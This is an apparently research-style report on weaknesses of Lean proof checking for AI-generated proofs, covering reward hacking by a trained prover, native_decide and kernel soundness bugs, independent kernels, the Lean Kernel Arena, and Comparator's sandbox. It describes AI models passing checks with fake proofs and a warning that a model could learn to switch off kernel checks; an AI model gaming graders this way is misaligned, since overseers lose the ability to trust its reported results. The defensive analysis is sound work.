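| Lean compiles the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The syntax tree also passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Comparing the target theorem removed only four of the hacking model's proofs. Checking the syntax tree removed 713 more, or 71% of those that remained. The repaired model scored much worse on the old measures, but it produced 74% more proofs that passed every check. The developers would have judged the hacking model better if they had kept the old reward.

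Even after the repair, 203 (29%) of the model's proofs that passed the first two checks failed the third. The figures do not separate continued cheating from honest proofs that happened to use a forbidden construction, so the rate of false rejections is unknown. The repaired model was also trained on the third check, so if the parser has a hole, training would have favoured proofs that fit it, and the 499 that passed would include them. The developers based their categories on tricks that the model had already used, which is a sensible start but provides little evidence about whether the check would catch new ones. An audit with a different tool would have been stronger evidence.

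Each way of inspecting a proof has its own blind spots:

| Kind of fake | Banned words | Syntax tree | Axiom list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom declared openly | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Axiom declared by code that assembles the word | Missed | Caught only if the grader forbids such code | Caught |
| Gap left by apply? | Missed unless the list includes apply? | Missed unless the grader forbids apply? | Caught, as sorryAx or a missing theorem |
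| Redefined term or added premise | Usually missed | Caught if the parser recognises the change | Missed |
| Theorem that code inserts without a kernel check | Usually missed | Caught only if the grader forbids such code | Missed |

The axiom list is the best single check in the table for proofs that assume too much. It needs a second check that compares the finished statement, including the definitions behind it, with a trusted copy. The grader should also collect the axioms from outside the submitted file, because a file that can change how Lean reads the "theorem" command could do the same to "#print axioms". Vamshi and Yang's method of adding "#print axioms" to the end of a submission has this weakness, but it was adequate for their purpose because they were looking for a known fault in models that showed no sign of tampering with the command.

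### Trusting the compiler

A strict list of permitted axioms also rules out `native_decide`, a tactic that many honest authors use. Lean can prove some statements by calculation, such as that 2 + 2 is not 5. The ordinary tactic `decide` runs an algorithm that checks whether the statement is true, and the kernel then does the calculation itself to check the result. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the algorithm to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom, so the kernel never repeats the calculation.

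Running compiled code as part of a proof can be much faster, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted computing base, along with every function for which a programmer has supplied a separate, faster version for compiled code. Lean uses the original definition of such a function in proofs and the faster version when it runs the program, and it does not require the two to agree.

Suppose that they disagree on a single input x. By its definition, the function f gives the value a, but the compiled version returns a different value, b. The kernel can prove f(x) = a from the definition, and native_decide supplies f(x) = b. Together these give

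a = f(x) = b.

Since the kernel can also prove that a and b are different, the result is a proof of False. A bug on one strange input, which might never matter in an ordinary program, is therefore as damaging here as an axiom of False. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that such bugs, both in the compiler and in the substituted functions, have led to proofs of False before, and they advise graders to ban native_decide or restrict it carefully.

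Trail of Bits' tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September 2026, called the faulty string function to get a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, far beyond the end of the string. The function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string, which contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the slice was empty, and native evaluation proved that it was not. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

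By comparison, Anthropic's genuine formalization of the theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. "#print axioms" listed four axioms for the fake proof: the three standard ones and "flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1". Anyone who allowed only the standard three would have rejected the proof without knowing anything about strings.

The fourth axiom appears under different names, which is a good reason for a grader to list the axioms it permits rather than those it forbids. The Lean Language Reference warns about Lean.trustCompiler, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the axiom Lean.ofReduceBool. In the Fermat example, Lean generated a new name from the theorem and the tactic, so a grader that rejected only the two older names would have accepted the proof.

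Lean's developers had a fix for the function's memory-safety problem ready about 90 minutes after the report and merged it about three hours after the report. Fixing the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code took them five days. However, fixing such bugs one at a time does not make native_decide safe against a search process, because the search would need to find only one more mismatch, which could be in any of the substituted functions.

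### What a ban costs

The Lean Language Reference considers native evaluation safer when a tactic calls it internally for a fixed purpose than when authors use it to run calculations of their own choosing. One such tactic, bv_decide, proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers and is popular for verifying hardware and software. The manual considers such uses generally trustworthy because the code involved, though large, is fixed and its developers have vetted it. A grader that permits only the three standard axioms rejects both kinds of native evaluation.

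There seems to be no published count of how many honest proofs a ban rejects. Many proofs can easily be written without native evaluation. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* includes an example in which the model plans a proof of a 1969 Putnam problem and uses native_decide to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. A strict grader would reject the finished proof because of this step, although Lean can do the calculation without its compiler. A model trained under a ban would presumably learn to use another tactic for such steps, so the ban would do little lasting harm in these cases.

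Authors can also let fast code find an answer and have the kernel check it. For example, to prove that 1,111,111 is not prime, a program outside the proof can search for factors. Once it finds 239 and 4,649, the kernel only has to multiply them. The program doesn't have to be correct, because the kernel's multiplication would expose a wrong pair of factors.

This does not work for every problem. If a theorem depends on checking billions of cases, there may be no short piece of evidence for the kernel to check. The kernel then has to go through every case, which can take far more time or memory than compiled code would. Ordinary "decide" can also get stuck on functions defined by certain kinds of recursion, because evaluating them means working through the proofs that the recursion stops. Banning native_decide therefore makes some legitimate computations impractical, even though native_decide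 can finish them easily.

Lean proofs that will be re-checked with lean4checker or Comparator also have to avoid native evaluation. Neither tool has access to Lean's compiler, so neither can confirm an answer that came from compiled code.

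## What does re-checking with an independent kernel add?

A second check of a finished Lean proof can use the official kernel again or a separately written one. lean4checker passes stored proofs through the official kernel, which exposes theorems that never went through it. nanoda is a different kernel, so it can also reject a proof that the official kernel accepts by mistake. Using both kernels makes a false acceptance much less likely, but not as unlikely as multiplying their error rates would suggest, because separate programs can share a mistake and a search process can exploit two different mistakes in one proof.

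### Replaying a proof through the official kernel

Code can add a theorem to Lean's environment without a kernel check, and importing the file later or listing the theorem's axioms won't expose it. lean4checker supplies the missing check by reading the theorems from a project's compiled files and sending each one to the kernel. If code has inserted a theorem that states False but stores a proof of 1 = 1, the kernel determines what the proof proves, compares that with the statement and rejects the theorem. Files without such tampering pass, because the kernel has already accepted the same terms.

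A replay checks only what the file contains. In Breitner's forum thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), Rute pointed out that lean4checker does not check which axioms a proof uses, or whether someone has removed the theorem the proof was supposed to establish. Similarly, DeepSeek's fake proofs passed because Lean had never stored the theorems.

Replaying a proof through the same kernel doesn't catch bugs in that kernel, because it will repeat the same mistake. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a proof of 0 = 1 that uses the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did leanchecker, a replay tool like lean4checker.

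### Writing the kernel again

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, while the official kernel is written in C++. Nanoda reads an export file, in which every part of every term has a numbered entry and refers to other entries by number. The format is bulky, and James Hanson noted in Breitner's thread that the export of one elementary fact about addition runs to 572 lines. But an export file contains only data, so a checker can read it without running any of the submitter's code.

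Re-checking with nanoda takes little processor time. In late November 2026 it took 16.0 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, against 33.7 minutes for the official kernel. Bailey attributes this to nanoda having only one job, which allows simpler data structures and memory management.

Lean 3 had several external checkers, but the rewrite for Lean 4 made them unusable. Carneiro wrote the kernel lean4lean to restore the protection they gave. It can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. It is written in Lean, so people can also use Lean to prove that parts of it are correct. This work exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel, although the proofs do not yet cover inductive types.

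Carneiro calls lean4lean an independent reimplementation. The Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* is more cautious, because Carneiro derived the program directly from the official C++ code and it probably shares some of that code's bugs. The page's description is more accurate, because a programmer who translates a kernel into another language may notice a mistake in a particular line, but is less likely to notice a missing check, since the original has no code for it.

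Mistakes can also spread between kernels without anyone copying code. Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote that the specification for external checkers was unclear and that there was little to rely on except the official kernel's behaviour. The obvious way to handle an unclear case in a new kernel is to do what the official kernel does, even if that is wrong.

### When do error rates multiply?

Suppose that the official kernel accepts a fraction e₁ of bad candidates and that nanoda accepts a fraction e₂. If their failures are independent, the fraction that gets past both is

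e₁ × e₂.

If two independent kernels each accept one bad candidate in a million, one bad candidate in a trillion passes both. In the example from Section 1, where one candidate in a million was correct, adding the second kernel would reduce the false share of accepted candidates from about half to about one in a million.

Without the assumption of independence, the fraction is

e₁ × P(nanoda accepts | the official kernel accepts).

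The second factor is the chance that nanoda accepts a bad proof, given that the official kernel has accepted it. If nanoda accepts one in ten of these proofs, about 9% of the proofs that both kernels accept in the example are false, which is much lower than half but far higher than one in a million.

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. If 99% of inputs cause no trouble and each program has an even chance of failing on any of the remaining 1%, each program fails on 0.5% of inputs overall. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both programs will fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.25%, 100 times higher.

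John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. At the time, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by running several versions written by different teams and combining their outputs by vote. Students at two American universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

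Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates implied only about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some of the students had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs.

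The reason for Knight and Leveson's result also applies to Lean kernels, since they all have to implement the same difficult features, but the experiment's numbers don't apply to proof kernels, which experts write and test over years. A second version still helped in the experiment, because most inputs that made one program fail did not make another fail. The evidence was only against multiplying the programs' failure rates.

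Their inputs were random, however, and a search process does not choose its candidates at random. Suppose finding a hole in either kernel takes about a million tries. A random candidate would get through both holes about once in a trillion tries. A search that receives separate verdicts from the two kernels can look for one hole, then the other, and combine them, which might take only a little over two million tries. The tries needed for each kernel then add instead of multiplying, even if the two bugs are unrelated.

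Not every pair of bugs can be combined this way. The part of the proof that exploits nanoda's bug must also get past the official kernel, which would normally reject it. Combining two bugs is easy if one kernel doesn't check some part of the proof at all, because that part can then contain whatever the other kernel wrongly accepts.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no "sorry" and relied on no axioms. Both the official kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it.

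The official kernel mishandled nested inductive types. A type's definition can have parameters. A list, for example, has one, the type of its items. A definition can also have a parameter that none of its fields mention, as if every list had a label that was not stored anywhere. Lean's developers call this a phantom parameter.

To process a nested type, the kernel replaces the inner type with a temporary one built from its fields. This step drops the value supplied for a phantom parameter, because no field mentions it. The kernel then checked only the temporary type, so it could accept a declaration with a meaningless expression in place of that value. A proof could then use the declaration to derive False.

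nanoda did check that position, but it had a separate bug in its handling of projections. A projection takes one field from a record, such as the year from a date, and names the type of record it expects. nanoda did not check the name. It would therefore accept a projection meant for one type of record but applied to another, somewhat like reading the year from a telephone number. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a test made from the case, has a malformed projection of this kind in the unchecked position.

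| Kernel | Checked the phantom parameter's value? | Rejected a mismatched projection there? |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, before its fix | No | No, because it never reached it |
| nanoda, before its fix | Yes | No |
| Both kernels, after their fixes | Yes | Yes |

According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, lean4lean was missing the same check as the official kernel, because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official code. Using lean4lean as the second checker would therefore not have caught a proof that exploited the bug.

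An ordinary definition could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the values of all parameters. Kumar's proof used code that sent the declaration directly to the kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two people who work with formal methods, reports that Lean gives an error when the same declaration is written as normal source text. Writing out a declaration this way is useful for investigating a suspicious proof, although a kernel's check would not normally include it.

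#### From publication to repair

Jeremy Chen reported nanoda's projection bug, and it was fixed, about a week before anyone reported the official kernel's bug. The fix came a few days before Kumar published the proof, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of False and opened issue #14576. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

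Comparator, the recommended tool for untrusted proofs, did not stop this kind of proof. It keeps the submitted code away from the checker, but the faulty declaration was ordinary data that remained intact in the export file. The proof had the intended statement and used only permitted axioms, so it passed Comparator's other checks. By default, Comparator then relied on the official kernel for the final decision, and that kernel had the bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug worked even with Comparator, and advises anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

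Brossard took the case as evidence that independent checking was not enough to protect against this flaw. The *Postmortem* argues that independent checking still works, since the proof needed two different bugs in two programs. Its argument is better supported, because the current version of nanoda did not have the bug the proof needed. Brossard's warning still applies to users who don't update their second kernel.

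#### Was the timing a coincidence?

The two bugs became known within about a week of each other. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner suggested that models had recently become good enough to find bugs of this kind, so several were likely to be found at about the same time.

If the model learned of the second bug by reading the report, public bug reports are a risk for anyone who has not yet installed the fix. If models are instead finding such bugs on their own, even a fully updated pair of kernels is less safe than its record suggests. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and both could be partly right.

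*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the Collatz proof as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses Candle, a checker with its own proof of correctness. The proof was not a case of a model cheating during training. People who reviewed it, including some who used Claude, could find the trick. The case is therefore strong evidence that one proof can get past two kernels, but weak evidence about how often a search would produce such a proof without a person wanting it.

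### Other bugs that nanoda caught or missed

nanoda rejected the false proof that exploited a 2022 arithmetic bug in the official kernel. A second kernel is most useful against a proof like this, which relies on a single bug and so gets past only the kernels that have it. Kumar's proof was harder to stop because it contained an exploit for each kernel.

Re-checking with an independent kernel can protect against arithmetic bugs, because kernels can use different software for large numbers. Lean uses a library called GMP. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases, and that kernels that don't depend on GMP will catch them. Lean's developers now require the newer version. They also limit the size of the numbers the kernel will handle, to keep its calculations within the range where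 GMP has been used most.

After the Collatz case, Lean's developers looked for related weaknesses. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another bug, in the kernel's handling of universe levels, that could be exploited against Comparator but not if the user also ran nanoda. Several of the other bugs could be exploited only when malicious code ran in the kernel's own process.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, then found three more ways to prove False, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes:

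| Source of the problem | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored results of equality checks (#14806) | Accepted the false proofs | Rejected them | No result reported |
| Test for whether something is a proposition (#14807) | Accepted the false proof | Accepted it | Believed not to have the bug |
| Overflow in a memory counter (#14838) | Vulnerable on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Not affected | No result reported |

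The equality bug came from an attempt to save work. When the kernel had found that A equals B and B equals C, it grouped all three and treated A and C as equal. This is mathematically correct, but the kernel's test misses some pairs of equal terms. It might fail to match A with C directly, then accept the match after testing the other two pairs, so its answer could depend on the order of its earlier checks. An OpenAI agent produced two exploits of this inconsistency, and nanoda rejected both.

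nanoda failed on the proposition bug. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a kernel must not let anyone extract data from a proof. If one proof contained the number 0 and another contained 1, treating the proofs as equal would make 0 equal to 1. Before allowing a projection, the kernel therefore tests whether the record is a proof. When the official kernel could not work this out, it gave the answer "no" instead of reporting an error, and the projection went ahead. nanoda accepted the same false proof.

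Two separately written programs failed on the same awkward input, much as Knight and Leveson saw. In the August case, nanoda accepted the false proof, while Lean's developers believed that lean4lean, the translated kernel, was safe. In the Collatz case, by contrast, lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug and nanoda did not. Knowing how a kernel was written gives a rough idea of which bugs it shares, but isn't enough to reliably predict how it will handle a particular proof. Running all three kernels would probably have caught both of these proofs, though it would have required one more check.

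The memory bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs run on, and not in the kernel's logic. A counter that tracked how many references a program held to an object could pass its limit and start again, after which the program might reuse memory that was still in use. nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so it was not affected. lean4lean is itself a Lean program, so it cannot offer the same protection against faults in that runtime.

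Breitner has also developed lean-inductive-models, a checker that translates inductive types into simpler forms before checking them. It therefore doesn't rely on the part of the kernel that handled nested types wrongly, and it caught both exploits of the equality bug. A checker that uses a different method in this way should share fewer mistakes with the official kernel than one that is only written in a different programming language, although the translation must also be correct.

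*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas, who disagree about whether such defenses will keep up. The bet is on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds that it is flawed. Both expect models to find more bugs. Max is betting that such a proof will appear, since training rewards models for getting past the checker. Thomas is betting against it, partly because Lean gives investigators many ways to examine a suspicious term. He also raises the possibility that there will be enough different kernels to make fooling them all impractical, but does not count on it.

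### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to compare kernels by running them on the same export files. Some files contain valid proofs, including all of Mathlib, and others contain invalid proofs that a checker should reject. By late November, the arena had 150 valid proofs, 97 invalid ones and 30 corner cases for which either answer is acceptable.

Each invalid proof tests for a specific mistake. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* came from a bug in nanoda. An inductive type has rules for computing with functions defined on it, and a kernel should derive these rules and compare them with the ones in the file. nanoda compared the file's rules with themselves, so they always matched. A file could therefore prove False by giving false rules for whole numbers. Tests like this help other kernel developers avoid the same mistake.

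The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject. It breaks ties by the time needed to check Mathlib, then by how many tests a checker declined. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support. Crashes and timeouts also count as declined tests, and declined tests do not count as errors.

The snapshot from late November has 36 entries, up from five checkers in February. They include programs in Rust, Haskell, COBOL and Fortran, and one in the typesetting language TeX. These are the results for the official kernel, the two best-known alternatives and the entry at the top of the ranking:

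| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Valid proofs declined | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, 4.35.0 | 97 of 97 | 150 of 150 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | 97 of 97 | 148 of 150 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | 97 of 97 | 143 of 150 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 minutes |
| nano-lean | 97 of 97 | 150 of 150 | 0 | 0 | 63 seconds |

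Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted no invalid proofs, though 12 of these declined at least one. The other nine each accepted one to six. One of them, metalean-fast, still accepted the test made from the Collatz bug four months after the official fix.

The ranking is a poor guide to which kernel is most useful. lean4lean comes 26th because it rejected seven valid proofs. The TeX program, overfull, ranks just above it, although it declined 50 valid proofs and could not finish checking Mathlib. This order makes sense for a test in which soundness matters most, but someone choosing a second kernel also needs one that can check real projects.

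Nanoda's perfect score on invalid proofs is slightly uncertain. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "nanoda"*, the test system cannot distinguish a rejected proof from some other failure in nanoda, so it records both as rejections. A crash would keep a false proof out, but it would not show that nanoda had found the mistake.

The number of entries also overstates the number of independent kernels. The list counts the official kernel's stable and nightly versions separately, and it includes the same version of kefir twice, compiled for different platforms. An earlier entry, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, was a modified copy of nanoda.

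The errors cluster on the same tests, as Knight and Leveson found with independently written programs. The nine checkers made 29 wrong acceptances, 16 of them on five tests involving nested types. Six checkers accepted the same invalid proof. Some of the nine are related, so these are not 29 separate mistakes. Even so, many developers seem to find nested types difficult, which supports Paulson's case for keeping them out of the kernel.

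A perfect score mostly means that a kernel avoids the mistakes its testers already know about. The official kernel did well in the Arena in February, yet version 4.28.0 accepts the Collatz test, which the Arena added only after people had discovered the bug. Carneiro says of testing in general that soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer did not think of an error and so did not write a test for it.

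The number of tests is also small compared with the number of candidates in a search. Even if the 97 invalid proofs were a random sample of what a search might produce, a perfect score would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below about 3%. A search that tries millions of candidates can exploit an error rate thousands of times lower. The tests are not a random sample either, since anyone can download them and a developer can keep correcting a kernel until it passes them all.

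## How is a proof checker kept out of reach of the proof it checks?

Even with a perfect kernel, a checker's verdict is worthless if the submission can change the theorem, the files on disk or the program that reports the result. This is possible in Lean because building a file runs any code its author put in it. Lean's developers therefore recommend building untrusted proofs in a sandbox, converting the result to plain data, and checking the data in a program that never runs the author's code. Comparator, their tool for this, has stopped an attack that got past simpler checkers. It cannot stop a proof that exploits a mistake in the kernel's rules, and its early users found it awkward to set up.

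### What a submitted file can do

Lean users write new tactics, notation and commands in the same language as their proofs. Without a sandbox, this code can do anything that the account running it can do. In *A better Lean checker* (2025), Rute asked for an official tool for checking untrusted proofs. Niels Voss, a Lean user, replied that a file could install a virus, perhaps disguised as a repair to the Lean installation, that makes Lean accept certain proofs from then on. Carneiro added that a file can run code just by being imported into another file.

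Replaying the proof through the kernel does not help if malicious code has altered the replay tool or the file that states the problem. The Lean Language Reference warns that once malicious code has compromised a system, no further check on that system is meaningful. Voss passed on a suggestion to think of Lean as a "proof compiler" that turns a script into a proof term for someone to check elsewhere, on a separate machine if necessary.

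The danger also affects people who aren't checking proofs for prizes. In *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?* (2025), Voss described a system that takes user requests, has a language model write Lean code, and then runs it. A Lean developer pointed to Mathlib's build servers, which use a Linux sandbox called landrun.

### Comparator, step by step

Henrik Böving wrote Comparator at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. It was meant for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve olympiad-style mathematics problems. A person the user trusts writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has "sorry" in place of a proof. The submitter supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. A short configuration file names the theorems to check and the axioms to permit. According to Comparator's documentation, the program then works as follows:

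1. It builds the challenge in a landrun sandbox. The sandboxed process can read the whole file system, but it can write only to the project's build folder and to /dev, where Linux keeps its device files.
2. A separate program, lean4export, reads the compiled challenge and writes its contents to an export file. This program runs in a sandbox too, without write access to the build folder.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way.
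4. It compares the theorem's statement in the two exports, along with every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
5. It searches the proof for axioms and rejects any that the configuration file does not permit.
6. It sends the solution, including whatever it uses from imported libraries, through the official kernel. If the user has switched on nanoda, that kernel must accept the proof as well.

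The submitter's code runs only during the build in step 3, but a carefully corrupted output file might still take control of the exporter that reads it. Böving therefore put the exporter in its own process. An attacker who took control of the exporter could send misleading text to Comparator, but could not make Comparator print "accept".

The challenge is trusted, so it does not strictly need a sandbox, and the documentation calls sandboxing it additional paranoia. In *FRO's new verifier* (2025), Böving told Rute that the checking logic took 176 lines of code, not counting the extra protection around it. A reviewer can read that in an afternoon, but the sandbox, the exporter and the kernel add far more code to the trusted computing base.

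### When "+" means multiplication

In an example from Rute's request, a challenge asks for a proof of the false statement 1 + 0 = 0. The submission contains exactly this theorem, but an earlier line makes "+" mean multiplication for natural numbers. Lean allows such changes because mathematicians use "+" for many operations, including ones on vectors and matrices. Lean determines which operation is meant by looking up a declaration called an instance.

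Since 1 × 0 = 0, the proof is short and the kernel correctly accepts it. The project builds, lean4checker reports no errors, and the list of axioms contains nothing improper. Even Lean's commands for displaying a theorem print "1 + 0 = 0".

The difference is visible only in the terms that the elaborator produced. In simplified form, with the normally hidden instance in brackets, the two statements are:

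```
challenge:   1 +[instAddNat] 0 = 0
submission:  1 +[localTimes] 0 = 0
```

Comparator finds two different names in the same position and rejects the submission, whatever its proof looks like.

A submitter could also keep every name but change what one of them means, much as LongCat-Flash-Prover did with "divides". The two statements would then match exactly, so Comparator also compares the body of each definition, then the definitions mentioned in that body, and so on down to the most basic ones.

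It always includes the built-in definitions that the kernel treats specially. An early version did not. In October 2025 Böving acknowledged that a solution could alter a built-in definition without detection if the challenge didn't use that definition, but thought such an attack unlikely.

The comparison is strict enough that it can reject correct proofs from honest submitters. If the solution imports different libraries from the challenge, Lean may find the usual addition by another route and produce a different term with the same meaning, which Comparator would reject. The developers of ByteDance's Seed-Prover used a looser test, in which Lean checks whether the two statements are equal by definition. Zhu reports that even this test rejected a few honest proofs. In some cases a routine line at the top of the file had changed the statement slightly, and the team had to inspect the proofs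 by hand.

When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, the challenge can leave a definition blank for the submitter to fill in. Comparator then checks only that the definition has the right name and type, depends on no forbidden axioms, and satisfies the theorem. If the task is to decide whether a conjecture is true, the submitter could give the conjecture itself as the answer and prove only that it is equivalent to itself. According to the documentation, definitions filled in this way always need a further check, possibly by a person.

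### What the guarantee assumes

Comparator's documentation promises that an accepted solution proves the stated theorem from the permitted axioms, provided that six assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| The challenge's imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy | Code there could change the meaning of the challenge itself |
| Nobody has already compiled the solution, or any other possibly hostile file, in the same place | Its code could have rewritten the challenge |
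| Landrun and lean4export are installed where Comparator looks for them | Comparator relies on them for isolation and export |
| Landrun works, and the solution does not exploit a bug in it to escape | Escaped code could tamper with the check |
| The official kernel is correct or, with nanoda on, at least one of the two kernels is | A kernel's mistake can survive every earlier step |
| The user is not running Comparator from a privileged account | Escaped code would gain the account's powers |

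Some of these six assumptions are stronger than they look. The sandbox depends on the operating system and the hardware. The command recommended in the documentation adds a restriction to guard against a known weakness in landrun, which a later version of Linux was due to fix. The assumptions also don't cover a challenge file that misstates the theorem.

A cautious user can avoid relying on landrun for the build by getting the compiled solution from another machine. Comparator then doesn't rebuild it, so the submitter's source code never runs on the checking machine.

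### SafeVerify and the malformed number

An independent developer known as GasStationManager wrote a similar tool, SafeVerify, before Comparator existed. Like Comparator, it compares a submission with a trusted target, replays the proof through the kernel and checks the axioms, so it catches a changed "+". But it reads .olean files, Lean's compiled files, and the user has to build them safely.

Lean loads an .olean file by mapping its bytes into memory and following the pointers in it. This is fast, and harmless when Lean wrote the file from well-formed objects. An export file contains only text, so the program that reads it has to rebuild every number and term from that text.

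This difference became important in January 2026, when Hanson, in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (2026), posted a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its only axiom was propext, one of the three standard ones. The submitted code used an unsafe conversion to pass off a negative integer as a natural number, then handed it directly to the kernel. No natural number is negative, and the kernel's fast arithmetic had no defense against one. Compared with

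M = 9,223,372,036,854,775,807,

the kernel found that the malformed number was not less than or equal to M, and also that it was not greater than M. Those two results contradict each other, so any theorem follows from them.

lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof because the .olean file preserved the malformed object exactly. Comparator rejected it because lean4export wrote the number as the text 4294967296, which Comparator then read back as an ordinary natural number. That number is far smaller than M, so the first of the two results was now false and the kernel rejected the proof.

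| | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the check | .olean files | .olean files | Export files |
| Compares the theorem with a trusted copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks the axioms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Builds the submission in a sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| Rechecks imported libraries | Optional | Not by default | Yes, the parts used |
| Malformed number | Accepted | Accepted before its fix | Rejected |

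Within six hours, SafeVerify's developer released a fix that checks for unsafe definitions before the replay. The tool had always been meant to forbid them, but it checked for them only after the replay had dropped them.

Böving called the number a red herring, because an attacker who can write arbitrary bytes into the kernel's memory could instead try bad pointers or tamper with the hash codes that the kernel uses when it compares terms. The kernel can't check every pointer it follows, so in Böving's view the only consistent defense is not to load .olean files. Nobody had yet carried out these attacks, so this was a prediction, but the reasoning is sound. SafeVerify's fix blocks one way of making a malformed object, and rebuilding from text would also remove malformed objects made in other ways.

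The Lean Language Reference's notes for version 4.33.0 give a rough measure of how much this separation helps. They list six fixes for definite or possible soundness problems. Four of the problems did not affect people who used Comparator, but the other two, including bug #14576, persisted after the export. Six bugs are too few to estimate what percentage of soundness problems the separation prevents.

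Comparator's own separation also has a weak point, because it runs the official kernel in its main process. According to the documentation, this is safe because the worst a proof can do at that stage is make the kernel accept it, and the same trick would work on a kernel in another process. That is a good argument when there is only one kernel. If nanoda is also enabled, a proof that corrupted the main process's memory could in principle make Comparator report success even if nanoda had rejected the proof. Böving wanted to move the replay into a separate process, but Lean's memory management made this difficult.

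### Speed and the sandbox

Rute made the request in May 2025, days after the fault in DeepSeek's proofs became known. SafeVerify and Lewis's autograder already did most of what Rute wanted, but neither had official support. Rute argued that any false acceptance by the official tool should cause as much alarm as a kernel bug, and that the tool's developers should fix it as quickly.

Bailey, nanoda's author, objected that replaying everything a proof depends on would be too slow for developers training a model. Böving later reported that Comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He guessed that training would need an answer within about a second. The expensive chips that train the model sit idle while the checker runs.

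Several people asked for a faster mode that would trust Mathlib instead of rechecking it. Böving refused to put one in the official tool, because "it passed Comparator" would no longer have a single clear meaning, but suggested that others could build one by treating a trusted library's theorems as permitted axioms and skipping their proofs. Rute warned that without a secure fast checker, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit Lean's front end. A model whose proofs were failing in the kernel might learn to switch off the kernel check.

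Both positions are reasonable, but together they allow developers to use a weak checker in training and Comparator only at the end. Comparator can then keep false proofs out of the published results, but the model will still have learned to produce them.

Comparator was adopted slowly at first. In December 2025, Rute asked people who were publishing AI-assisted proofs whether they used it (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025). Boris Alexeev, who had worked on many Erdős problems, had not used it and relied on manual checks or a personal script that was "definitely easily exploitable". He was put off by the assumption that nobody had compiled the solution before, since an author compiles a proof many times while writing it. Rute replied that the author could keep the challenge somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and run the final check on a fresh machine.

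Rute also thought the rule guarded against hacking that was beyond the abilities of AI at the time. That was a fair view in December 2025, but by September 2026 OpenAI's models had found three ways to make Lean prove False.

Installation was another obstacle. Rute called the landrun requirement "quite onerous" because landrun needed Linux and a programming language that nothing else in Lean used. Hanson spent an evening on error messages about incompatible files before getting Comparator to run with an older version of Lean. Gross, in *comparator* (2025), reported a different error in a very small project, and Böving suspected a fault in the replay code. Morrison then began publishing a matching version of Comparator for each Lean release. Reservoir, Lean's package index, listed 33 versions by autumn 2026.

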